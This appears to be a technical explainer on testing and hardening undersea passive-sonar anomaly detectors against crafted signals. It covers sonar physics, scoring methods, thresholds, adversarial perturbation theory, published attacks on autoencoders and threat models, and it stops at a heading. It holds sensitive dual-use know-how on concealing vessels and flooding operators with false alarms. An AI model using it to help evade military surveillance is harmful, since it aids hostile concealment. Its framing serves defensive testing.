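# Testing and hardening undersea anomaly detectors against deliberately crafted signals

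## How undersea listening systems flag anomalies

Undersea surveillance systems listen for ships, submarines and underwater drones. Many use passive sonar, which detects sounds without sending any out. Their underwater microphones, or hydrophones, sit on the seabed, hang from buoys or trail behind ships. They record far more than human operators can examine, so software screens the recordings first. An anomaly detector is screening software that models what the sea normally sounds like at a given place and raises an alarm when a new sound differs from that. An opponent who understands how the detector measures this difference may be able to craft sounds that keep a real vessel from raising an alarm or cause many false alarms in an empty sea. How hard this is depends on the processing steps between the sound and the alarm.

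The US Navy built the first large listening network, SOSUS (the Sound Surveillance System), in the 1950s. Cables linked rows of hydrophones on the seabed to shore stations, where trained staff searched paper printouts of low-frequency sound for Soviet submarines. Detectors that measure sound energy later took over part of this search, according to *Broadband Passive Sonar Track-Before-Detect Using Raw Acoustic Data* (Bossér, Lundberg Nordenvaad and colleagues, 2024). Machine-learning models followed, and *Machine Learning for the Internet of Underwater Things* (Omeke, Abubakar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the US defence research agency DARPA has deployed thousands of floats that classify vessel sounds on board.

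### Sound, loss and noise

A moving vessel gives off noise across a broad range of frequencies, along with narrow tones from anything that turns or vibrates at a steady rate. A five-bladed propeller turning twice a second produces tones at 2 Hz (the rate at which the shaft turns), at 10 Hz (the rate at which blades pass), and at multiples of both. Pumps, generators and gears add other tones. *From Signals to Evidence* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists these shaft, blade and machinery tones among the cues that identify a vessel and show what it is doing.

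Acousticians give the strength of a sound in decibels (dB), which express a ratio on a logarithmic scale:

level in dB = 10 log₁₀ (intensity / reference intensity)

An increase of 10 dB means ten times the power, and 20 dB means a hundred times. A sound's decibel level also depends on the reference intensity it is compared with. According to DOSITS's *Introduction to Decibels*, part of an educational website on sound in the sea, scientists use as the reference the intensity of a wave with a pressure of 1 micropascal in water but 20 micropascals in air. That difference alone raises underwater figures by 26 dB, so they look alarmingly high to anyone used to figures for traffic or aircraft.

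What decides whether a system can hear a vessel is the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), signal power divided by noise power, in decibels. DOSITS's *SONAR Equation* gives it for passive sonar as

SNR = SL − TL − (NL − AG)

where SL is the source level, the strength of the sound one metre from the vessel; TL is the transmission loss on the way; NL is the noise level at the receiver; and AG is the array gain, the noise that a group of hydrophones can reject by listening in one direction.

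DOSITS's *Sonar Equation Example* applies the sonar equation to a climate project that sent sound at 75 Hz from a seamount off California to a receiver 3,000 km away near Hawaii. The source level was 195 dB. The sound lost 74 dB as it spread in all directions over the first 5 km, another 28 dB as it spread sideways between surface and seabed, and only about 1 dB to absorption by the water, or 103 dB in total. Noise, mostly from shipping, was 75 dB in each hertz of frequency, or 91 dB over the receiver's 37.5 Hz band. The receiver was a single hydrophone, which has no array gain, so the SNR was 195 − 103 − 91 = 1 dB, and signal and noise were about equally strong. Signal processing then recovered about 46 dB by searching for the exact pattern that had been transmitted. A surveillance system has no such copy of a hostile submarine's noise.

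Submarines are also much quieter than that transmitter. Weinberg and van der Merwe (2025), in *Passive Sonar Sensor Placement for Undersea Surveillance*, assume a level of 133 dB per hertz for a conventional submarine on electric drive at 4 knots and 68.5 dB per hertz for the noise, both around 100 Hz. They require an SNR of 10.9 dB for a detection, so the sound can lose at most 53.6 dB on its way to a single hydrophone. If it spreads equally in all directions, it loses that much in roughly 480 metres. Under the same assumption, making a vessel 6 dB quieter halves the distance at which a hydrophone can detect it. SOSUS reached hundreds of kilometres because it had large arrays, searched for individual tones, and lay in a deep layer of water that channels sound.

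Background noise in the sea changes constantly. Omeke and colleagues put shipping noise at 10 to 1,000 Hz, with levels above 100 dB near commercial routes; breaking waves add noise over a wide band that grows with the wind, and colonies of snapping shrimp produce clicks above 200 dB at close range. Shipping noise is the most difficult of these because it overlaps with the sounds used to tell ships apart. Hummel, Gansekoele and colleagues note in *The computation of generalized embeddings for underwater acoustic target recognition* that the sounds that best distinguish one type of ship from another lie between 50 Hz and 1 kHz. The water also affects how sound travels. Its speed is about 1,500 metres per second but varies with temperature, salinity and pressure, which bends the path differently by day and by season. In shallow water, echoes off the surface and the seabed can trail the direct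 sound by more than 100 milliseconds. The same ferry on the same route can therefore produce quite different recordings in March and August, and a detector has to treat both as normal.

### Beams and spectrograms

One hydrophone on its own gives little idea of where a sound comes from. An array does better, because a sound wave reaches its hydrophones at slightly different times. If two of them stand 15 metres apart and the sound arrives along the line between them, the farther one picks it up 10 milliseconds later. A delay-and-sum beamformer exploits this. It takes a candidate direction, reverses the delays that a sound from there would have, and adds the channels together. Sound from that direction then adds up in step, while sound from elsewhere partly cancels. Bossér and colleagues write the resulting energy as

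B(ψ, y) = ‖H(ψ)ᵀ y‖²

where y is a batch of samples from all the hydrophones, H(ψ) is a matrix that holds the delays for direction ψ, and the double bars with the square mean the sum of the squared values. If the noise at each hydrophone were unrelated to the noise at the others, forty hydrophones would yield an array gain of 10 log₁₀ 40, or 16 dB. Real sea noise falls short of that ideal. In the sea-trial recordings of Bossér and colleagues, noise from one moment and direction resembled noise from the next, and it left streaks in the bearing-time record (a picture of energy by direction and time) that look much like a vessel.

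The system then cuts the sound from each beam into short stretches and measures the energy at each frequency. This produces a spectrogram, which shows how the sound's energy spreads over frequency and time. Sonar staff call the low-frequency version a LOFARgram, after "low-frequency analysis and recording", the technique that SOSUS used. On it, a steady machine tone appears as a thin line along the time axis against speckled noise, and the line bends if the vessel changes speed.

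Even a weak tone can produce a visible line. Noise is spread across all frequencies, so a narrower band contains less of it but still contains all of a pure tone. If the receiver near Hawaii had listened for one such tone in a band 1 Hz wide instead of 37.5 Hz, the noise would have dropped by 16 dB and the tone would have stayed just as strong. This is why passive sonar relies so heavily on these lines, and why navies work to suppress them. Ships have become quieter and the lines harder to find, according to *Underwater Target Recognition based on Multi-Decision LOFAR Spectrum Enhancement* (2021). Analysts also use DEMON (detection of envelope modulation on noise) to look for the rhythm that a propeller imposes on broadband noise.

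### Detecting, flagging and naming

A spectrogram can be used for three tasks that people often confuse. Detection means deciding whether any vessel is present. Anomaly flagging means deciding whether the sound departs from what is normal for the place. Classification, which sonar researchers usually call recognition, means naming the type of vessel or the individual ship. A ferry on its daily run should be detected, treated as normal and classified as a passenger ship. An unfamiliar underwater drone should be detected and flagged as an anomaly, but it belongs to no class in the training data, so a classifier trained on only four types of ship will wrongly assign it to one of them.

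Most public research tests how well systems name the source of a sound. Panteli, Santos and Humphrey (2025) found in *AquaSignal* that all other public work on DeepShip, a widely used set of ship recordings, was about telling its classes apart. Hummel and colleagues trained a model on unlabelled ocean sound but still judged it by how well it helped to name ship types and marine mammals. The corpus *ONCship* (2026) is also for ship recognition. Zhang and colleagues treat both detection and recognition, but they tested recognition first and left detection in strong noise to a companion paper. Research probably favours naming because researchers can look up the type of a passing merchant ship but have hardly any recordings of real intruders. Because of this focus, most published accuracy figures do not measure how well anomaly detectors work.

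Studies that test anomaly flagging usually get around the shortage by treating a known class as unknown. *Underwater Acoustic Networks for Security Risk Assessment in Public Drinking Water Reservoirs* (2021) describes a test in which researchers removed one class of sound from the training data, trained on the rest, and counted the missing class as the anomaly when it reappeared. They repeated this for eight classes. Panteli and colleagues did something similar with tugboats, but their detector learned almost entirely from ocean background without ships, so any vessel, even a routine cargo ship, would be an anomaly to it. Their test therefore measures vessel detection more than the ability to pick an odd vessel out of normal traffic.

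### Four ways to score an anomaly

An anomaly detector assigns each input an anomaly score, which measures how far the input departs from normal. Detection methods differ mainly in how they define normal.

The oldest compares energy with the local background. Sonar engineers call it a constant false alarm rate (CFAR) detector. For each direction and moment it takes the beamformer energy B, fits a bell curve to the energies in neighbouring directions and recent moments, and checks whether B lies too far out on that curve. As a score, this amounts to

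s(x) = (B − μ) / σ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the neighbours. If the noise really followed a bell curve, a score above 3.7 would occur by chance about once in 10,000 tries. Sea noise has heavier tails, meaning that extreme values turn up more often, so the true rate can be higher. The method needs no training, but it also discards a good deal, because a vessel that stays slightly below the threshold for ten minutes leaves no trace. Bossér and colleagues built an alternative that works on the raw hydrophone samples and gathers evidence along a possible track before it decides. In simulations it could detect a target at an SNR 4 dB lower than a CFAR-based tracker needed. On recordings from a sea trial it raised the detection distance from 250 to 390 metres, which is about what 4 dB should buy if sound spreads evenly in all directions.

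An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses its input to a short list of numbers and then tries to rebuild the input from them. Developers train it on normal recordings only. It becomes good at rebuilding normal sound, and the score is the error that remains:

s(x) = ‖x − x̂‖²

Here x is the input, typically a spectrogram, and x̂ is the rebuilt version. An unfamiliar sound should be rebuilt badly because it contains patterns the network never had to compress, but this is not guaranteed, since training does not penalise the network for rebuilding abnormal sounds well too. *Deep One-Class Classification* (Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues, 2018) identifies choosing the amount of compression as the main difficulty. With no compression, the network copies every input and no sound scores high, while too much makes it return an average, so that normal sounds score high as well. The right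 amount is hard to find without examples of anomalies.

Ruff and colleagues proposed Deep SVDD (deep support vector data description) as a more direct method. A network φ with weights W turns each input into a point in space, and training pulls the points for normal inputs towards a fixed centre c. It does so by minimising their average squared distance from c, plus a penalty on large weights. The score of a new input is its own squared distance:

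s(x) = ‖φ(x; W) − c‖²

This method fails if the network maps every possible input to the centre c, because the training error is then zero but the detector is useless. Ruff and colleagues proved that this collapse is an optimal solution when training may also move the centre, or when the network's layers contain constant offsets (bias terms). They therefore leave out the offsets and fix c in advance as the average output of the untrained network on some of the training data. The finished detector is compact because it stores only the weights and the centre, not the training recordings. Their experiments used images, not sound.

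The last method does keep recordings, or rather their embeddings, the lists of numbers into which a network converts them. The score is the distance from a new input to the k-th nearest stored normal example:

s(x) = d_k(x)

With k = 1, d_k(x) is the distance to the closest match. Wilkinghoff and Tan (2026), in *Can We Predict kNN-Based Anomalous Sound Detection Performance from Embedding-Space Geometry?*, report that scores of this type, computed with networks pretrained on general audio, give the best results on recent public benchmarks for faulty machine sounds, which use factory recordings rather than ocean data. The method handles rare normal sounds poorly. If the store holds thousands of calm nights and a handful of storms, a new storm lies far from its nearest match and looks abnormal. Wilkinghoff and Tan analyse a correction that divides d_k(x) by the average distance to a larger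 group of neighbours. This largely removes the effect of how densely the examples are packed, and it improved detection in their experiments.

*Anomalous Sound Detection Using Separation Features and Paired-Mixture Representation Learning* (2026) scored the same embeddings of machine sounds by distance to the nearest stored example and by distance from a single mean, adjusted for the spread of the data. The nearest stored example gave an overall detection score of 64.20%, and the single mean gave 57.11%. Some normal recordings lay far from the mean but closely matched particular stored examples. Normal sea sound probably also falls into separate groups, such as quiet nights, rain and regular ferries. The result does not carry over fully to Deep SVDD, because Deep SVDD trains its network to draw all those groups together, while this comparison used the same embeddings for both scores.

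### Setting the threshold

The detector raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. A false alarm is an alarm with no contact of interest present, and a missed detection is a real contact whose score stays below the threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases missed detections.

Since examples of anomalies are scarce, developers commonly set the threshold from normal data. They run the detector on normal recordings and choose a percentile of the scores. At the 99th percentile, one normal input in a hundred will set off an alarm, provided that future inputs resemble the recordings. *Canonical Polyadic Decomposition and Deep Learning for Machine Fault Detection* (2021), a study of machine sounds, mentions the errors on the training recordings as one possible basis for the threshold. This is convenient but tends to set the threshold too low, because an autoencoder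 reconstructs its training recordings more accurately than new ones. It is safer to use normal recordings kept out of training.

Panteli and colleagues set the threshold at the 70th percentile of the errors on ocean background, so 30% of that background lies above it. Their system analyzes two-second clips, or 43,200 a day, so a single hydrophone in an empty sea would produce nearly 13,000 false alarms a day. A threshold at the 99.99th percentile would reduce this to about four, but the system would then miss many faint vessels. The reported accuracy of 91% is hard to reconcile with the 70th-percentile threshold. If the test data were 99% background, as the description of the experiment suggests, a 30% false-alarm rate would limit accuracy to about 70%. Either the test data must have contained a different share of background, or that background must have differed from the background used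 to set the threshold.

Weinberg and van der Merwe's formula gives 10.9 dB as the SNR a simple energy detector needs to catch half of all targets with a false-alarm probability of 1 in 10,000. By the same formula, accepting a false-alarm probability of 1 in 100 lowers the required SNR to about 7.5 dB, which extends the detection range by nearly half, assuming simple spreading. Catching 90% of targets at the original false-alarm probability raises the required SNR to about 19.4 dB, which reduces the range to less than 40% of its original value.

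Researchers who want to compare detectors without fixing a threshold often report the AUROC, the chance that a random anomaly scores higher than a random normal input; 50% is guessing. Wilkinghoff and Tan derive a lower limit for it:

AUROC ≥ m² / (V_normal + V_anomaly + m²)

where m is the gap between the average scores of anomalies and normal inputs (on a logarithmic scale, and assumed positive), and the two V terms are the variances of the scores, a measure of their spread. The limit is often far below the real value, but it makes plain that a wide spread among normal scores hurts as much as a small gap. Mixing conditions widens the spread. If storms score higher on average than calm days, the difference between the two averages adds to V_normal, and a single threshold for both will produce most of its false alarms in bad weather.

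Alarms go to a sonar operator, who can look at the spectrogram and bearing history, listen to the sound, and decide whether to send an aircraft or a ship. This check can catch false alarms but not missed detections, which go unnoticed unless someone is still watching the raw displays. Zhang and colleagues observe that present systems typically return a yes or no, a class name, or a confidence figure that may be badly calibrated. An operator who receives only a score has to search the spectrogram for machinery lines. Zhang and colleagues propose having a language model describe the physical evidence, such as the shaft frequency and machinery lines, before it gives a verdict, and have tested this on simulated recordings of four vessels.

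## Why a small crafted change can move an anomaly score

An opponent can pass unnoticed by keeping a vessel's anomaly score below the threshold, without silencing the vessel. If the opponent knows how the model computes that score, a very small change to the sound, called a perturbation, may be enough. An adversarial example is an input that someone has perturbed to make a model err without changing the correct answer. In this case, the vessel is still there, but the detector does not flag it.

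Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, looked for the worst perturbation of a given size. The largest size that a test allows is its perturbation budget, and theirs let each entry of the input change by at most a small number ε. The sea adds much stronger noise to every recording, but random changes to some entries raise the score while changes to others lower it, so their effects mostly cancel. A crafted perturbation changes each entry in the direction that pushes the score the same way, so the small effects add up.

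### How small changes add up

The effect is easiest to calculate for a linear score, which multiplies each entry of the input by a weight and adds up the results:

s(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

A spectrogram with 512 frequencies and 128 time steps has n = 65,536 entries. Suppose that in normal conditions the entries are independent, with an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and that some weights are 1/256 and the rest are -1/256. The squares of the weights then add up to 1, so the weights have a norm (length) of 1 and the normal score has a standard deviation of 1. If the noise follows a bell curve, a threshold of 3 gives a false alarm on about one normal input in 740.

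Now an opponent changes every entry by 0.01, upwards where the weight is negative and downwards where it is positive. The score changes by

−ε (|w₁| + … + |wₙ|) = −0.01 × 65,536 × 1/256 = −2.56

A contact that scored 4 now scores 1.44 and raises no alarm. If the opponent had chosen the signs at random, the score would typically have changed by ε times the norm of the weights, or 0.01, which is 256 times smaller than the crafted change of 2.56. At each entry, the background noise fluctuates a hundred times as much as the perturbation (which is at −40 dB relative to the noise), yet the noise typically moves the score by only 1.

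To bring this contact's score down to the threshold, the opponent needs an even smaller change, about 0.004 per entry, which is the distance from the score to the threshold divided by the sum of the absolute weights. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) derives the same kind of method for a linear classifier. It adds that, in linear cases, an adversarial example exists if the input lies closer to the model's boundary than to the true boundary. Otherwise, a perturbation large enough to change the model's answer would also change the correct answer.

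Goodfellow and colleagues tested the argument on a linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s. When each pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, could change by up to 0.25, the model's error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. They also found that training a neural network on images with random changes of ±0.25 gave it little protection. It still misclassified 86.2% of adversarial examples, compared with 89.4% for a network without that training. By analogy, noisy training recordings alone do not make a detector hard to fool.

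The spectrogram example simplifies several things. Neighbouring entries of a real spectrogram are related, which can make the score vary more on normal sound, so that a shift of 2.56 stands out less. The opponent in the example knows the sign of every weight and can raise or lower each entry separately, whereas a real sound changes many entries together and reaches the hydrophone distorted. Real anomaly scores are also nonlinear functions of the input. The example's equal weights let this opponent shift the score the most. A detector that monitors one machinery line, at a single frequency over 128 time steps, would have weights of 1/√128 there and zero elsewhere, and the same budget per entry would move its score by only 0.11.

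### What makes anomaly detectors easier to fool

An anomaly detector trains only on normal data, whereas a classifier trains on examples from both sides of its decision boundary. Training therefore shapes the detector's score for sounds similar to the normal recordings and leaves it largely unconstrained for other sounds. Training includes no check that the score stays high for a faint submarine, or that it falls only when the submarine leaves.

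Some designs do limit how quickly the score can change. Li, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable, Explainable and Provably Robust Anomaly Detection with One-Step Flow Matching*, built a detector for tabular data that learns from normal rows only, and proved that its score is Lipschitz-continuous. This means that some constant L satisfies

|s(x + δ) − s(x)| ≤ L ‖δ‖

for every perturbation δ, where ‖δ‖ is its length. Such a guarantee helps only if L ‖δ‖ is smaller than the gap between the contact's score and the threshold. The linear score above meets the condition with L = 1, and a change of 0.01 in all 65,536 entries has a length of 2.56. The guarantee holds, and the detector still misses the contact.

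An opponent can also exploit autoencoders' ability to rebuild some unfamiliar sounds well. The simplest kind, a linear autoencoder, represents each input as a mixture of fixed patterns. If it has learned patterns for rain and for a ferry's tones, it can rebuild any mixture of the two without error, so the anomaly score is zero even when the tones are ten times stronger than any ferry's. An opponent can look for a version of the vessel's sound that matches one of these mixtures, even if that version doesn't resemble any real recording.

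Detectors that compare an input with stored recordings do not share this problem, but the variety of normal sea sound makes them vulnerable in another way. If the score is the distance to the closest stored example, a crafted signal needs to resemble only one of them to score low. Every storm or ferry recording that developers add to prevent false alarms also gives an opponent another sound to imitate.

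Equipment widens the range of normal recordings further. *Sonar-based Deep Learning in Underwater Robotics* (Aubard, Madureira and colleagues, 2024), a survey mostly of sonar that sends out sound, describes the system's own noise, interference from other sonars and differences between sonar brands. If such variation doubled the spread of normal scores in the linear example, the threshold would have to rise from 3 to 6 to keep the same false-alarm rate, and the detector would miss the contact that scores 4 even without an attack.

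Most contacts are also faint, because a hydrophone covers more area at long range than at short range. If the score is proportional to the power received and the sound spreads equally in all directions, the score falls with the square of the distance. A shift of 2.56 then hides every contact that would have scored between 3 and 5.56. Those contacts lie in the outer 46% of the hydrophone's coverage area, so the detection range shrinks by about 27%. Making the vessel 2.7 dB quieter would have the same effect. For an opponent who has already spent heavily on quiet machinery, a perturbation could be a cheap way to get the equivalent of a few more decibels of quieting.

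### Autoencoders under attack

Experiments on other kinds of data confirm that autoencoders are easy to mislead. In *Robustness of Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection Under Adversarial Impact*, Goodge, Hooi and colleagues (2020) used sensor readings from two test facilities for water treatment and distribution. They trained autoencoders on about 500,000 normal readings from one plant and just over a million from the other. The test sets held about 450,000 and 128,000 readings, of which 12% and 6% came from periods when experimenters had deliberately interfered with the plant. Goodge and colleagues then tried to disguise these anomalies as normal. One attack added random changes and kept those that reduced the reconstruction error. The other repeatedly calculated which change would reduce the error fastest and applied it. Both attacks hid anomalies, but the second was more effective. Neither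 attack changed the normal readings, so the experiment measured only missed detections, which are the main concern when an intruder controls its own sound but not that of passing ferries.

Goodge and colleagues traced the weakness to abrupt changes in an autoencoder's output when its input changes slightly. They proved that if an ideal autoencoder always returned the closest point to the input that it could produce, a perturbation of length ε could change its reconstruction error by at most ε (if the error is measured as distance rather than squared distance). Their defence brings a real autoencoder closer to this ideal.

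Even an autoencoder with a perfectly stable output leaves plenty of room for an attack on a large spectrogram. Suppose it always returns zero, the normal average. If the spectrogram has 65,536 independent entries that follow a standard normal distribution, the squared error averages 65,536 and has a standard deviation of √(2 × 65,536), or about 362. Shrinking every entry by 1% lowers the score by about 1,300, or 3.6 standard deviations, without changing the output. A 0.09 dB drift in the hydrophone's sensitivity would have the same effect, so real normal scores would vary more than this calculation assumes, and a usable detector would have to correct for overall loudness.

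The calculation may explain an apparent contradiction in the literature. *Revisiting Role of Autoencoders in Adversarial Settings* (2020) concluded from experiments with images that autoencoders and the features they use are inherently robust. But an anomaly score measures the gap between the input and its reconstruction, so an opponent can still move the score by changing the input, even if the reconstruction stays stable.

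Later attacks had large effects. Lo, Oza and Patel (2021), in *Adversarially Robust One-class Novelty Detection*, perturbed both normal and anomalous images of handwritten digits. A plain autoencoder's AUROC fell from 96.4% to 5.1%, meaning that nearly every anomaly scored lower than a typical normal image. The defence of Goodge and colleagues did little better, with its AUROC falling from 92.5% to 10.4%. These figures overstate the danger from an intruder that can change only its own sound, because part of the fall came from raising the scores of normal images.

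An opponent may not need to control much of the input either. *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems* tested a similar detector on data from a water distribution plant. Altering 4 of 82 sensors reduced the share of anomalies it caught from 68% to 12%. Replaying old normal readings caused more alarms unless the attacker controlled at least 95% of the readings, because the copied values no longer fitted the rest. An undersea opponent who plays a recording of a fishing boat could face the same problem, since the submarine's own noise would still be present.

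A small crafted change can also raise reconstruction error. *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer, 2026) describes attacks on three detectors that classify an image as AI-generated if an autoencoder rebuilds it accurately. Changing each pixel by at most 10/255 of its range made generated images hard to rebuild, so they passed as real. The same altered images worked against all three detectors because all three rely on the same kind of error. In an undersea detector, higher error would indicate an anomaly, so this kind of attack could flood operators with false alarms from ordinary traffic.

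### Competing explanations

Nearly a decade of work has produced no widely accepted explanation for why learned models are so sensitive to particular small changes, as *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) notes. Three proposed explanations matter most here, and each implies a different remedy.

Goodfellow and colleagues attributed neural networks' vulnerability to small crafted changes to linearity. Designers build the networks largely from linear operations because these are easier to train, so the sum in the spectrogram example should carry over to them. As evidence, the researchers showed that a single step in the direction given by a linear approximation was enough to fool many networks.

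*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the linearity explanation on networks made of many linear pieces joined together. If the explanation held, an image and its adversarial version should lie on the same piece, or on pieces with similar slopes. The straight line between them instead crossed many pieces, more than a line in a random direction did, and the slopes along it differed from the slope at the original image by more than 250% on average. In networks trained to resist attacks, the line crossed up to five times fewer pieces than in ordinary networks, so the robust networks were more linear. This is strong evidence against excess linearity as the cause. Many small changes to the input can still add up to a large change in the score, since an attacker can recalculate the best direction after each step and keep lowering the score even where it curves.

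The second explanation is that inputs simply have too many dimensions. In the linear example with equal weights the shift is ε√n, so the same budget that moves the score by 2.56 on 65,536 entries would move it by only 0.32 on 1,024. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, give a geometric version of this idea. They started from random noise, altered it until an image classifier was at least 90% confident that it showed, say, a cat, and repeated this many times. They then counted the directions in which the resulting images varied, using

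d = (λ₁ + … + λ_D)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_D²)

where the λ are the variances along the D independent directions of the data. The result is 1 if the images vary in a single direction and D if they vary equally in all. For small colour images with 3,072 values, the region that an ordinary network accepted as one class had about 3,060 dimensions. Real photographs of the class had between 10 and 20. A region that extends in almost every direction comes close to any point. In a simplified model, the average squared distance from a random image to such a region fell from about 500 to about 50 as the region grew from a few dimensions to all of them.

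Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional class regions resisted attacks better. This is a correlation, and training against attacks might cause both the lower dimension and the resistance. The experiments also used classifiers, which must assign every image to a class, whereas an anomaly detector can reject an input. A good detector should accept only a thin region around normal sound. An analyst could check this with the same method, by starting from noise, adjusting it to lower the anomaly score until the detector accepts it, and measuring the dimension of the accepted region.

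*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) proposes a third explanation: data contain patterns that predict the right answer but that a small perturbation can reverse. Models use these patterns because training rewards accuracy, but people do not notice them. To demonstrate this, Ilyas and colleagues perturbed training images until a network mistook them for another class, then labelled them as that class. The labels looked wrong to people, but a new network trained on these images learned to recognise ordinary images, so the perturbations must have carried real information about the classes.

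Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated this experiment in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* with a similar result, but found that it covers only some adversarial examples. They showed each example to four copies of the attacked network, trained in the same way from different random starting points. If the perturbation also changed the copies' classifications, they concluded that it had altered a pattern in the data rather than exploited a quirk of one network. Small perturbations often relied on quirks, and larger ones mostly altered patterns. Separately, they applied slight random crops, rotations and colour changes to adversarial images. Of those chosen not to fool other copies, 86% went back to their original class, while 95% of ordinary adversarial examples kept the false one. Underwater, echoes and changing sound paths distort every signal, so a perturbation that depends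 on a quirk would probably fail more often than one that changes a real pattern in the sound.

Two of the newest studies link these patterns to how networks store information. A network can represent more features than it has neurons by letting features share them, which is called superposition. Features that share neurons interfere, so an attacker can shift one by making tiny changes to many others. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) used artificial data in which the experimenters chose the fragile features in advance. Training against attacks made the network drop exactly those features, and with fewer features to store, it had less need for sharing. The explanations therefore overlap, and *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) likewise attributes the vulnerability to several factors.

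Fragile features seem the most useful explanation for undersea detection, but the idea needs some adapting because Ilyas and colleagues defined a feature's usefulness by how well it predicts a label, and anomaly detectors train without labels. Sonar also relies on fragile patterns for good reason. A faint machinery line carries little energy and is easy to alter, but it may be the only sign of a quiet submarine. A detector that learned to ignore such lines would be harder to fool but would also miss more submarines.

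### Model flaws and physical limits

A perturbation can lower a score by exploiting the model or by removing the evidence. Better training can help only in the first case. The spectrogram example illustrates both. In independent noise of variance 1, the best possible detector for a known pattern separates it from noise by a number of standard deviations equal to the pattern's length. Suppose the contact's pattern has a length of 10, but the detector's weights pick up only 4 of it. The perturbation reduces the score from 4 to 1.44, while the pattern's length falls only from 10 to about 9.3. Nearly all the evidence is still in the recording, and a better detector would find it. If the weights had matched the contact exactly, the same scores would mean that the pattern's length had fallen from 4 to 1.44. The perturbation would then have cancelled most of the sound, and no detector could recover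 it.

A vessel can also be too quiet to detect without cancelling anything. Consider an energy detector that averages the power of n independent noise samples. If the noise has power N and follows a bell curve, the average varies with a standard deviation of N√(2/n). A weak signal of power P raises the average by P. The detectability, or the shift in standard deviations, is therefore

d = (P/N) √(n/2)

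where P/N is the SNR as a plain ratio. At d = 1 the detector does poorly: its AUROC is about 76%, and with a false-alarm probability of 1 in 10,000 it catches only about 0.3% of targets. To stay at d = 1, a signal may have a power ratio of 0.01 (−20 dB) if the detector averages 20,000 samples, but only 0.001 (−30 dB) if it averages 2,000,000. Listening a hundred times longer gains the defender just 10 dB.

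A moving vessel may pass out of range before the detector collects enough samples. A band 100 Hz wide gives about 200 independent samples per second, so 20,000 samples take 100 seconds and 2,000,000 take nearly three hours. In that time a submarine at 4 knots travels more than 20 km, but the single hydrophone in the earlier example could detect a submarine only within about 480 metres.

The total signal energy that can stay hidden grows with the square root of the number of samples. In 2013, Boulat Bash, Dennis Goeckel and Don Towsley proved a similar rule for secret communication, now known as the square-root law of covert communication. A sender and receiver who share a secret key can exchange a number of bits proportional to √n over n uses of a noisy channel, while an eavesdropper does hardly better than guessing whether they are communicating. If the number of bits grows faster than √n,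 either the eavesdropper detects them or the receiver makes errors. A submarine has less freedom because it cannot reduce its noise indefinitely as the listening time increases. At a constant −20 dB, its detectability would reach 10 after 2,000,000 samples if it stayed in range that long.

Both results assume that the listener knows the noise level exactly, which is unrealistic at sea. Even an uncertainty of 0.1 dB is about 2.3% of the noise power, more than twice the power of a signal 20 dB below the noise. An energy detector that relies on an absolute noise level cannot distinguish such a signal from a slight increase in wind or distant shipping, however long it averages.

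The limit also depends on what the listener knows about the signal. If the listener knew the vessel's waveform exactly, comparing the recording with it would give a detectability of √(nP/N). For 20,000 samples at −20 dB that is about 14, compared with 1 for the energy detector. Real listeners never know a hostile vessel's sound this well, but a steady machinery tone gives them part of the advantage, so they may still detect a contact that an energy detector misses.

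More hydrophones can supply evidence that the recording lacks, but training the model differently cannot. Forty hydrophones have an ideal array gain of 16 dB, which lowers the limit at each one from −20 dB to −36 dB. To match this, a single hydrophone would have to record for 1,600 times longer, or about 44 hours instead of 100 seconds.

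## Deciding which opponents and signals to test against

Before testing a detector, an analyst has to decide who might try to fool it. A detector that withstands a submarine adding faint sounds to its own noise may still fail against someone who can alter the data on the cable to shore. A threat model is a written description of the assumed opponent that specifies its goal, where it can interfere, what it knows about the detector, and how much it can change the signal (its perturbation budget). Without all four, the analyst can't tell what an attack success rate of 90%, for example, means for a real array.

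### The four parts of a threat model

An attacker may try to hide a real vessel, use a decoy (a convincing false contact) to draw a ship or aircraft to the wrong place, or cause so many false alarms that operators stop answering them. Hiding is probably the hardest, because the vessel has to sound normal, while almost any unfamiliar sound can set off an anomaly detector. What to measure depends on the attacker's goal: the share of real contacts missed, the share of decoys that operators pursue, or the number of false alarms per day.

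An opponent can interfere in the water, on the data link, or in the training data (by slipping in recordings that train the detector to accept its vessels). In the water it can only add sound or change the sound its own vessel makes. On the data link it could alter individual channels or replay an old recording. *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, 2022), a study by the US research organisation RAND, excludes digital intrusion, partly because an opponent inside a military network could do more damage in other ways. That reasoning seems weaker for a surveillance array, because its owner will notice a dead cable and send a ship. An opponent may well prefer to tamper with the data and leave the array apparently working.

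White-box and black-box attacks assume opposite extremes of what an opponent knows about the detector, and most real opponents are somewhere in between. They may know what type of network it uses, or have recordings from the same waters, without knowing the weights or the threshold. Opponents also differ in how much feedback they get. In some black-box attacks, the attacker sends a model thousands of inputs and observes how its output changes. An opponent at sea can send a vessel past the array and see whether an aircraft comes to investigate, but this gives only one unreliable yes-or-no answer per voyage. A threat model should therefore include the number of such trials the opponent gets.

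The budget needs a unit that makes sense at sea. Image studies usually limit the change to each pixel, but a submarine commander controls a sound source, so it is more natural to compare the power of the added sound with the power of the vessel's own noise. If r is that ratio and the two sounds are unrelated, the vessel becomes louder by

10 log₁₀(1 + r) dB

and a plain energy detector can hear it √(1 + r) times as far away, assuming that sound spreads equally in all directions. A perturbation 20 dB below the vessel's noise lengthens that range by 0.5%, one 10 dB below by 5%, and one of equal power by 41%. This is what the opponent pays for fooling the learned model if the defender also runs an older detector beside it.

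### An example for a seabed array

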